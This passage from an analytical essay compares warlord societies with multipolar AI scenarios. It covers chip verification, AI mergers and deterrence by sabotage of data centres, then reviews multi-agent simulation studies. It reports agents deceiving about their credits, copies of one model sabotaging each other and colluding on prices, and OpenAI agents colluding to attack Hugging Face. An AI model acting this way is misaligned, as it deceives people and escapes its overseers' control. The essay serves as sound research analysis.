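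They also calculate when two blocs would keep such an agreement. For illustration, suppose the present balance is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race 1.5, losing it 0 and a catastrophe that hurts everyone −1. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the side that cheats first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth about 0.91. That is less than the present balance, so both sides keep the agreement. If winning is worth 2, cheating is worth 1.25, and they keep it only if they put the risk of catastrophe above 20%. Such an agreement would therefore depend heavily on how much each side wanted to win.

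There are good reasons to doubt that the hardware would work. Its developers have said it might take several years to build. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a chip would be harder to spot. Inspectors who tested one chip in a thousand would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. A thief might need just one tampered chip to extract a model. A state that secretly found a way round the rules could veto any change to them and be the only one free to ignore them.

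Inspection can be difficult even when a company is willing. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Militias have the same problem, since showing a rival where their guns are also tells him where to attack. Companies can partly solve it with confidential auditors and contracts enforceable in court. States and autonomous systems would need something like the proposed chips.

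The commitment problem carries over to AI actors almost unchanged. They may eventually have better solutions to it than warlords did, such as reading each other's code, but these solutions don't exist yet. Nobody can currently read an AI system's intentions from the billions of numbers that make up its weights, and a system could show one program and run another.

### Copies and mergers

The FDLR survived defeat by hiding in a forest, and an AI system could survive by leaving copies of itself on computers around the world. Its rivals could then seldom be sure of eliminating it, and in Skaperdas's example war stops being worthwhile when victory eliminates the loser only half the time. The ability to copy could therefore discourage war, as long as the surviving copy can get chips to run on, since without them it is no more of a threat than an exiled warlord without men.

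Copying also makes it easier to enter the contest. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can run a new AI actor by paying only for the computers. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, new lords keep entering until they have used up nearly everything that protection saves. The supply of chips would limit entry, much as land limited the number of lords.

A militia's members also hold back in battle because each risks his own life, and Hausken found that this can limit an arms race. Copies of an AI that all have the same goal would not have this reason to hold back. If AI actors are made up of such copies, Hirshleifer's harsher prediction applies, and those actors can coexist only while decisiveness is low. Experiments with AI agents could test whether copies do act as a single actor.

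The least familiar possibility is that AI systems merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AI systems with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Companies that merge avoid some of this work but then have to make managers and employees serve the new owner. AI systems might largely avoid that problem by building a third system to pursue both their goals. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes this as combining their utility functions, the numerical scores that represent what each system wants.

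Suppose two AI systems have 60% and 40% of the power, and war between them would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting gives them an expected 48% and 32%. If they instead built a joint successor that weighted their goals 60 to 40, they would get roughly 60% and 40%, so both would prefer that. They could build the successor where both can watch, and transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once.

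Current AI systems cannot merge in this way, and merging requires goals that somebody can write down and add together. If merging ever works, many powerful AI actors could become one without fighting, and faster than control of Iceland's 39 chieftaincies passed to six families. There would be complete order among the AI actors, but people would lose whatever they had gained from the rivalry. An AI system that lets people shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that does not, which would leave the more obedient systems out of the coalition.

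Companies already merge, but competition authorities can forbid it. States rarely do.

### States and chip suppliers as outside powers

Foreign patrons kept several of the human wars going, and in Tajikistan rebels made peace after they lost their refuge abroad. AI companies depend on outsiders at least as much as those rebels did. The companies need electricity, permits and chips, and Aarne and Petrie note that no country can yet make the most advanced chips by itself. A few governments and suppliers could therefore cut off what an AI company needs, or provide it to a rival.

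Patrons who compete with each other restrain their clients less, as happened with Pakistan, Iran and Uzbekistan in Afghanistan. Governments competing over AI may likewise not want to restrain their developers. African Futures and Innovation reports that the US government temporarily blocked exports of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, because of its skill at finding software flaws, but relented for fear that the US would lose its lead over China.

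States that rely on AI have no government above them, but those that import their chips have suppliers who can put pressure on them. An autonomous AI system would depend on outsiders only until it controlled its own factories, mines and power stations. After that, the closest human cases would be early Iceland and the Nuer, where rough equality lasted longest, but neither had a weapon that could decide a war in a day.

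### Sabotage in place of a ruler

If no ruler can stop one actor from pulling ahead, its rivals might. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage will deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that has discouraged nuclear war.

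A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often. After that, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because large data centres are easy to damage. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

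Sabotage directly addresses the commitment problem by keeping a rival from getting new weapons. It is also less destructive than the wars in the human cases, if it is limited to computers. To keep it limited, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a project broke the rules.

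The threat deters only if states can see what their rivals are doing and stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes this a condition of stability and suggests that states could also keep less AI infrastructure, so that nobody could break out quickly. If a rival has an 80% chance of noticing a secret project and an 80% chance of stopping it once noticed, the project still has a 36% chance of going ahead. With three such rivals acting independently, that falls to about 5%, though each may wait for another to take the risk.

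*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two further problems. Deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some may not have heard of it or may not be convinced. It is also probably temporary, because better chips and methods will let developers do more with smaller and less visible facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. The threat of sabotage makes escalation more likely, but so does racing without that threat.

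Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI, and place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think an attack most likely. A state could race ahead unpunished if Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong, but if they are right, a government could start a war by mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder deterrent, in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI computing through the chips themselves.

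Sabotage could let several AI powers survive without bringing peace between them, much as shifting alliances did for Kabul's factions. It would probably hurt fewer people than the fighting in Kabul did if it targeted only remote data centres, but hospitals and power grids increasingly depend on the computers in those centres.

All of this applies to states. A company that sabotaged a competitor's data centre would be committing a crime, so it would have to persuade a government to act instead. Autonomous systems could also threaten to sabotage each other's data centres, but the threat would deter a system with copies in a hundred places less, because losing one data centre would do it much less harm.

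## How groups of AI agents have behaved without a ruler

Researchers can also test whether AI systems respond to threats and shared interests as people do. They put several AI agents (language models that act through software tools) into a simulated world and count how often the agents cooperate, steal or attack. Most agents tested so far were weak by the standards of late 2026 and had nothing real at stake, but these experiments are still the most direct evidence of how AI systems treat each other when little or nothing restrains them.

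### Five towns with laws but no police

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five versions of the same simulated town for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles, more than 40 places and over 120 tools. Agents died if they ran out of energy. A constitution banned theft, violence, arson and deception, and the agents could add to it by voting, but nobody punished crimes.

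| Model running the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Many, until the agents died | A few proposals, no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| All four | 3 | 237, most of them early | Many votes, 15 new articles |

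The survival figures mostly measure how well agents looked after themselves, not how violent they were. All ten Gemini agents lived even though they kept attacking each other and burning buildings, while the GPT-5-mini agents all died despite committing few crimes. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, concluded from the published logs that agents had died from lack of energy, sometimes while holding unspent credits, and that crime had gained the criminals nothing of value.

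The Claude town was peaceful, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases there in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when its account showed otherwise. That was more than in any other town.

Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it, so testing each model alone can't show how a mixed group will behave.

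The evidence that agents behave worse around badly behaved agents is very weak, since it rests mainly on those three crimes. The change in the Grok agents is much larger, but it has another possible explanation. The profile for one of the ten roles, Anchor, includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". A Grok agent played Anchor in the Grok town, but a Gemini agent played it in the mixed town. The Grok agents may have become calmer partly because none of them had that role. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Grok agent who played the risk researcher also had a high crime rate in the Grok town.

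### Whether punishment deters an AI agent

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then asked what would happen if somebody enforced the laws. They couldn't get the original software, so they built a smaller town from the published prompts and logs and ran it 79 times, for two or three simulated days each. All the agents used a newer Grok model. Two of the three authors designed the record-keeping protocol that the study tests, and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which leaves less room for their stake in these designs to affect the results.

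The agents committed no crimes when the software refused every attempt. Punishment was much less effective. In ten runs, any victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report reduced the offender's influence, which determined its pay. In five of these runs, proof depended on witnesses, and 42% of reports succeeded. In the other five, a signed record of every action provided the proof, and 92% succeeded. The agents committed 154 crimes in the runs with witnesses and 118 in the runs with the record.

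Punished agents kept committing crimes, with a median of one simulated hour between a sanction and the same agent's next crime. One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. In its reasoning, it treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

But criminals in this town could still expect to gain more influence than they lost. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with witnesses. Even a criminal who cared only about influence would have continued. With certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain from intimidation. The experiment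 therefore can't show that AI agents ignore a penalty large enough to deter a person.

The other nine agents may have responded to the risk of punishment. Together they committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when proof was certain. However, their instructions also told them that a reported crime was always proven, and that statement alone may have caused the difference.

Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them, 32 times in these ten runs, or about 12% of all crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these attacks as retribution. If Anchor had chosen its victims at random, each of the nine other agents would have suffered about 11%, so the count doesn't distinguish revenge from Anchor's ordinary violence. Either way, reporting a crime gave agents little protection.

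This tested punishing individuals, which is only part of how feuding societies deter violence. A Nuer killer's relatives shared the penalty, so they had good reason to restrain him. No other agent was punished for Anchor's crimes. A fairer comparison would be to fine a whole group of agents for what one member did and see whether the others restrained it.

Punishment had mixed results in other experiments too. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models played a game in which each could pay to punish others for contributing too little to a common fund. Punishment slightly reduced contributions, partly because agents often punished the most generous contributors. Agents that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round, so they showed no sign of the retaliation that drives a feud.

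*MemeEconomy* (2026) had agents earn points by choosing what to post. They chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a moderator removed one of their posts and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. The agents most inclined to post harmful content would also have had the most posts removed, so this difference doesn't show that removal made them worse. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, however, cite one study in which threats of harsher punishment lowered simulated crime, and another in which costly punishment helped agents running on one model keep cooperating.

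### When the referee cheats

In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the town. When that organisation was honest, no crimes occurred in five runs. The researchers then programmed it to cheat. It allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against agents of the other two organisations. When each organisation instead checked every action, and no action took effect without the others' approval, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

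Most of this follows from the design, as the authors acknowledge. It clearly illustrates the problem with Konrad and Skaperdas's ruler, who can rob the people he guards. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol itself.

The victims were expected to stop complaining or strike back, but they did neither. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host never upheld any, and no agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. Unlike Somalis after Siad Barre, these agents apparently did not learn to distrust whoever ruled them, though they had only two simulated days to learn it.

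### Sharing a fund with a king

A ruler may also emerge among the agents. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents that could rob each other made agreements in which one would obey another, until a single sovereign ruled them all. The simulation included such agreements as an option in order to test Thomas Hobbes's theory of how states begin, so it is weak evidence that agents would invent a ruler on their own.

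In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what agents do once one of them has more power. Four agents running on the same model share a fund of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each may take up to $30 a round. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, but the fund collapses if less than $12 remains. Each dollar an agent takes is worth a third of a dollar to it, while each dollar left in the fund is worth a quarter of a dollar to each of the four. In a single round, taking a dollar is therefore slightly better for the agent than leaving it, but much worse for the group.

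In the unequal versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who has the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a "king", who may take everything that is left. In the last version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the fund. For six of the eleven models, the table gives the share of five runs in which the fund lasted all twelve rounds.

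| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many of the kings looted where Olson's bandit would have taxed. If the other three agents each take $15 in the first round, $75 is left. A king who also takes $15 keeps the fund at its full size and earns 20 a round, or 240 over twelve rounds. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 and then nothing. If a village's wealth doubled every year, Olson's bandit would need only a slightly better than even chance of staying to prefer taxing it, and these kings knew the game could last twelve rounds. The GPT-4o-mini kings took an average of 96% of what was left, and the fund collapsed after a single round.

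In separate tests, the six models chose the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92% of the time, so difficulty with the calculations doesn't explain why they failed. Security of tenure restrains an armed actor only if it acts on what it knows about the future, and these models often failed to do that.

The success of the equal groups somewhat supports the idea that equality restrains AI agents, but the result depends on the game. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which agents shared a resource as equals and 43 of 45 combinations of model and setting ended in collapse. Borah's equals were also copies of one model and could not attack each other, so they were not much like rival militias.

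### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents change the rules. Five agents shared a fishery for twelve rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round to avoid starving. They could write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote, and software enforced the laws that passed. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, so every group survival figure comes from 40 runs.

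When the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, self-government raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. That difference could be due to chance once Rehm allows for the number of comparisons he made. When the lake's yield fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents, self-government raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%. This agrees with Hirshleifer's condition that rivals can coexist only if each can earn enough to survive.

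The agents proposed expelling some members early as a remedy, but they nearly always voted it down. When one agent could pass laws alone, 15% of groups avoided starvation. That figure rose to 27.5% when the group started with 100 units in reserve, usually because the agents shared the reserve and kept all five members. It also reached 27.5% when the models reasoned longer before acting, but those groups succeeded by expelling members.

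Agents' votes on expulsion depended heavily on how the proposal was presented. In one test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be removed and the removal was immediate, and 55% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the removal came later. Most voters understood that the delayed law would remove somebody. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. A group like this could not rely on votes to protect its weakest member, because whoever worded the proposal could largely decide the result.

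Agents that could attack each other have also done so when resources ran short. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents shared food when it was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the larger models attacked others more than 80% of the time.

### When copies fight and when they collude

Copies of one model do not always act as a single actor. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon began sabotaging one another's work. In most of the 120 runs with two older models, either one copy forced the others out or the copies never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

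In several of those runs, the copies agreed to a speed contest, and the losers gave up their own assignments. Nobody could have forced them to keep that promise, and warlords seldom kept such promises. However, the winner had looked for ways of measuring speed that favoured its own language. Agents that made a truce also often asked a human to settle the dispute, so they were not really managing without a ruler.

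Copies of the same AI have cooperated much more quickly when they had the same goal. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold identical goods, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. They matched each other's prices to the penny even without one, much as Medellín's drug sellers agreed on the price of a packet.

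The most serious case happened outside a simulation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test communicated with each other and together attacked the company Hugging Face over several days. About 1,200 agents were involved in the communication, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).

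Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, calls this collusion in a setting meant to keep the agents independent. He found no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents contributed to the behaviour, so it may not be common to all AI systems. OpenAI had also relaxed some safeguards for the test.

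Shared goals therefore seem to matter more than shared origins. Copies fought when their assignments conflicted, while those with the same aim joined forces even where their developer expected them to work alone. This makes it hard to count the rivals in a multipolar scenario, because a thousand agents with the same goal might amount to one armed actor. It also weakens the hope that many AIs would check one another, unless their goals differ.

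### How far these results reach

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody has yet created a real society of AI agents. Its members would need their own objectives, shared rules and the freedom to decide how to act, and enough of them would have to interact for long enough to produce patterns that no individual explains. Existing experiments meet only some of these conditions. Ten agents in a town are too few, and Anchor sought conflict because somebody had written a paragraph giving it that role. Its behaviour is good evidence that a Grok model will play a troublemaker when told to, but weak evidence about what an AI system would want without an assigned role.

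Single runs are especially unreliable. In the first pair of runs in an earlier study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents committed 123 crimes in the run with certain proof and 21 in the run with witnesses. That pair alone would suggest that certain proof made crime about six times as common. In the last pair, the counts were 2 and 65, and over all five pairs the totals were nearly equal, at 260 and 267. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report the same general outcome each time, but they published counts from only one run per town, so small differences between the towns mean little.

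The results also become outdated quickly. Akkil and colleagues used cheap versions of models that were current in early 2026, and several of Borah's models are older still. Anthropic's newer models settled conflicts that its older ones did not, and Mythos 5 did so far more often than models released only months before it. It would be a mistake to assume that future systems will be as violent as the Grok agents or that they will keep getting more peaceful. More capable models also sometimes locked the others out before making peace, and an agent that could do lasting damage might destroy its rivals before reaching that point.

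These experiments can't test whether a balance among much more capable systems would last, because no agent in them could build weapons, design a better successor or gain a decisive lead. The July attack is better evidence of what agents will do when nobody has assigned them roles, since the target was real and nobody had asked them to work together. But it was one incident with one company's agents, and there is no comparison group to show which conditions caused it.

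## Why armed rulers protect civilians, and whether AI actors would

In the human cases, armed actors protected civilians mostly when they lived on what civilians produced, recruited fighters from among them, or expected to stay in the area. Where these reasons were weak, civilians could suffer badly even after the armed groups stopped fighting each other, as they did under Haiti's Viv Ansanm.

The evidence is weakest for the claim about fighters. Villagers in eastern Congo were measurably better off under army units made up mostly of outsiders, but not under militias from their own ethnic group. Somalia fits the claim better. The *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples* reports that after 1991, militias from the powerful clans looted and expelled minorities who had no place in the clan system. In 1991 and 1992, armed groups used scorched-earth tactics against Bantu and other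 farmers between the Juba and Shebelle rivers.

An AI actor that could produce, fight and administer without human labour would not need civilians to produce goods or serve as soldiers. In Olson's account, a bandit who expects to stay spares farmers only because he wants a share of their future harvests. An AI actor might expect to stay for centuries, but it would not have that reason to spare civilians, even if AI actors were at peace with each other.

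### Rulers who can live without taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's power through votes or revolt. They expect AI to remove the first reason by replacing workers, and to weaken the second by giving rulers better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. They compare the result to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource instead of its citizens' work.

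A ruler could lose interest in people long before their work becomes worthless. Suppose a ruler receives a third of any increase in national income, and each dollar spent on schools raises that income by $4. The ruler gets back $1.33, so the schools stay open. If competition from AI halves what the pupils will later earn, each dollar adds $2, of which the ruler gets 67 cents. A ruler who cares only about revenue would then close the schools, although the country would still gain twice what they cost.

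But rentier states have varied widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, kept the same autocrat for decades, and later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with advanced AI would have less to fear.

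Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet living conditions are among the best in the world in Norway and among the worst in the Congo, so a government's source of income doesn't by itself determine how it treats people. Norway already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil.

Armed groups with outside money face a similar temptation. In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) argue that foreign funding gives rebels less reason to win civilians over, because they no longer need civilians' resources. They add that some sponsors, including democracies, may restrain the rebels they fund. An AI company's investors and customers might likewise restrain it while it needed their money.

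### Armies and offices without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from governments to economies and cultures. People influence all of these deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because they all depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and, unless someone redistributed the profits, much of their influence as customers.

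A government that relies on human soldiers can't badly mistreat the population they come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will inevitably conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI should replace human operators, and asks whether AI-run weapons could ever allow such disobedience.

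In the human cases, fighters often disobeyed or deserted, but seldom for the sake of civilians. The Georgian militiamen who arrested their patron Ioseliani did so to keep their jobs. Relying on human soldiers did not prevent the shelling of Kabul and Las Anod. Since many victims of war were never protected by soldiers' disobedience, automating armies would make less difference to people in their position than to people whose army consists of their own neighbours and relatives.

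Rivalry among equals could speed this up. A state that kept human soldiers and officials while its rivals automated might fall behind, so each state has a reason to automate even if all of them would prefer to wait. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system follow its designers' intentions is not enough.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but lose control over the direction of the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI actors outbid them for land and energy. Redistribution could prevent the second outcome for a time, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

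*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while AI still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power.

### Carvalho's comparison with colonialism

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He is less worried about AI escaping human control than about the people who control it. Feudal lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food, so even a brutal lord needed peasants. The owners of capable AI and robots would not need anyone in this way. Carvalho thinks they would have no material reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and might undo public schooling and health care.

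This part of his argument doesn't require a monopoly. He imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays taxes and hires cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and clean its home. Nobody would then be buying or selling anything the state could tax. A thousand such families could live in peace with each other and do nothing for anyone else.

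Carvalho's closest precedent is the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals, hunting and local political institutions. Many communities could then neither maintain their old way of life nor join the new economy. He fears that AI could do similar damage by making skills seem pointless. Suppose an AI program improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85%. Students see this and stop learning to code, so the program beats 95% of the next generation without improving further.

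The comparison shows that a society can lose abilities it has had for a very long time. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people merely stop being useful. Colonial governments also confiscated land and broke up families, so these cases don't show how much of the damage came from the loss of useful work.

### If one AI in ten is friendly

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use their Lag-Attack-Defense model to examine whether several AI systems would survive, and they also argue that people would be safer if several did. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly and can speak up for people.

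If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%. But if all twenty developers used the same flawed training method, either all or none of the AIs might be aligned, in which case the chance would be only 10%.

The argument also works best when alignment is rare. Suppose that many AIs keep people safe only if the AIs stay at peace and the friendly ones can protect people during that peace. If the friendly ones have a 50% chance of doing so, many AIs are safer than a single ruler as long as the chance of lasting peace is above 20%. But if each AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, a single ruler is safer unless the chance of lasting peace is above 80%, even if friendly AIs always protect people in peacetime. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of long conflicts between AIs, but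 on balance they still prefer many AIs to one.

Somalia is a rough test of whether having about a tenth of the power protects a group. Its minorities together get one seat in nine in parliament, though *State of the World's Minorities and Indigenous Peoples 2015* (2015) puts them at between a fifth and a third of the population. Those seats have not kept them safe. Good Governance Africa reports that members of the Darood clan have been seizing land and houses from minority communities in Kismayo.

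The Rahanweyn did better. According to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), other groups marginalised them until the early 1990s, but they gained power in the southwest from the middle of that decade and no longer count as a minority. An aligned AI with a tenth of the world's power would have much more than a few seats in a weak parliament, so the Rahanweyn may be the closer comparison. But the Rahanweyn were defending themselves, while a friendly AI would have to use some of its strength to defend others.

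### People as allies of stronger powers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that people could be useful coalition partners even if most AIs are unfriendly, as small states are in international politics. How useful they would be depends on how the rest of the power is divided. If two AI actors each have 49% and people have 2%, whichever side people join has a majority. If three AI actors have 40%, 35% and 23%, any two of them can outweigh the third without people's help, so people's 2% is worth very little.

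Even a useful ally may not be safe once the war is won. The Taliban turned on the Hazara leader Mazari, and the president whom Tajik commanders had installed turned on many of them. People would have the same commitment problem with a victorious AI, and would be less able to enforce a bargain than those commanders were.

The presidents of Tajikistan and Georgia are a more hopeful precedent, because warlords who were much stronger still needed them to obtain foreign aid. Human governments might be useful to AI actors for a similar reason, if no one else could grant permits, land or legal standing. But the presidents' position was valuable because rich outsiders insisted on dealing with them. If AI actors controlled most of the wealth and traded mainly with each other, there might be no such outsiders.

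### AI that cares about people

Developers try to train AI systems to care about people, but nobody trained warlords this way. If the training succeeds, an AI actor might protect people even when it gained nothing from them. The human cases neither support nor rule out this possibility, because nearly all the armed actors in them had to make a living.

An AI actor that gives some of its wealth to people need not fall far behind its rivals. Suppose two actors start with equal wealth and grow equally fast, but one gives people 1% of its wealth every year. After ten years it has 90% as much as its rival. If both then spent everything on a fight with a decisiveness of 1, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, the generous actor would win 47% of the time. After a century it has 37% as much as its rival. A generous actor could therefore survive for decades,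 but over a very long rivalry it would need allies, or rules that made its rivals give too.

The cases suggest that an armed group that cares about civilians also needs to be strong enough to protect them, since Congo's village militias may have been too weak to keep other gunmen out.

It also matters whom an AI system cares about. A system trained to serve its owner faithfully could help that owner abandon everyone else, as Carvalho fears. An AI actor that is an organisation or a state may use only well-behaved systems and still have no reason to look after people who neither work for it nor vote.

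### Whether property rights would hold

People might also live on what they own. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that once AIs outcompete people economically, people's whole stake in the future will depend on whether today's laws, contracts and property rights survive.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi thinks people's property rights could survive if AIs owned property too. He asks why the other American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, when they could easily defeat it. His main answer is that a seizure would make everyone wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that depended on the same property law as people would have the same reason not to rob them, even if people's labour was worthless.

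*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting people's. For comparison, a farmer who takes his hens' eggs gives his neighbours no reason to think he will rob them. The supplement also describes an imaginary city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the important decisions, and predicts that the humans living there would soon hold the real power.

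Somali history supports the reply. The customary law that settled disputes between clans gave many minorities little protection. Good Governance Africa describes how Hawiye clan militias seized the homes of Mogadishu's Benadiri minority in the 1990s. But southern Somalia's cattle trade grew during that decade, so robbing outsiders evidently did not destroy everyone else's trust in property.

A single legal system for everyone would not necessarily have helped, because whoever controls the law can use it to take property as well as to protect it. Cultural Survival reports that in the 1980s, army officers, politicians and businessmen took land from Gabaweyn farmers in the Gedo region. They sometimes used a 1975 land reform law, and otherwise used bribes, threats and gunmen.

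Assadi tests his argument on conquests. The British did not confiscate all property in India, but colonists in Tasmania killed or removed the whole native population. He attributes the difference mainly to the size of the gap in technology and organisation, and to whether there was anyone to negotiate with. Dependence on labour explains these two cases about equally well, since the British depended on Indian taxes and trade, while the settlers in Tasmania wanted land.

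Assadi also discusses the Cherokees, whom the American government removed from their land despite its treaties with them. He argues that this hurt the government because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises. But it did not make American settlers' own property insecure, and that insecurity is the kind of damage that would have to deter AIs from robbing people.

His argument depends on AI developing gradually, with many different systems joining human companies and institutions. He gives a rapid explosion in AI software only a 5–10% chance. He made that estimate before METR found that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed, though a doubling is well short of an explosion.

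Even secure owners could lose their influence. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within two centuries it was a minor force, often without violence, because most of the growth went to newcomers with factories and railways. People could similarly be rich but nearly powerless. If their share of the economy shrank by a tenth each year, it would halve in under seven years, but if the economy grew by 30% a year, their total wealth would still rise by 17% a year.

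### While AI actors still need people

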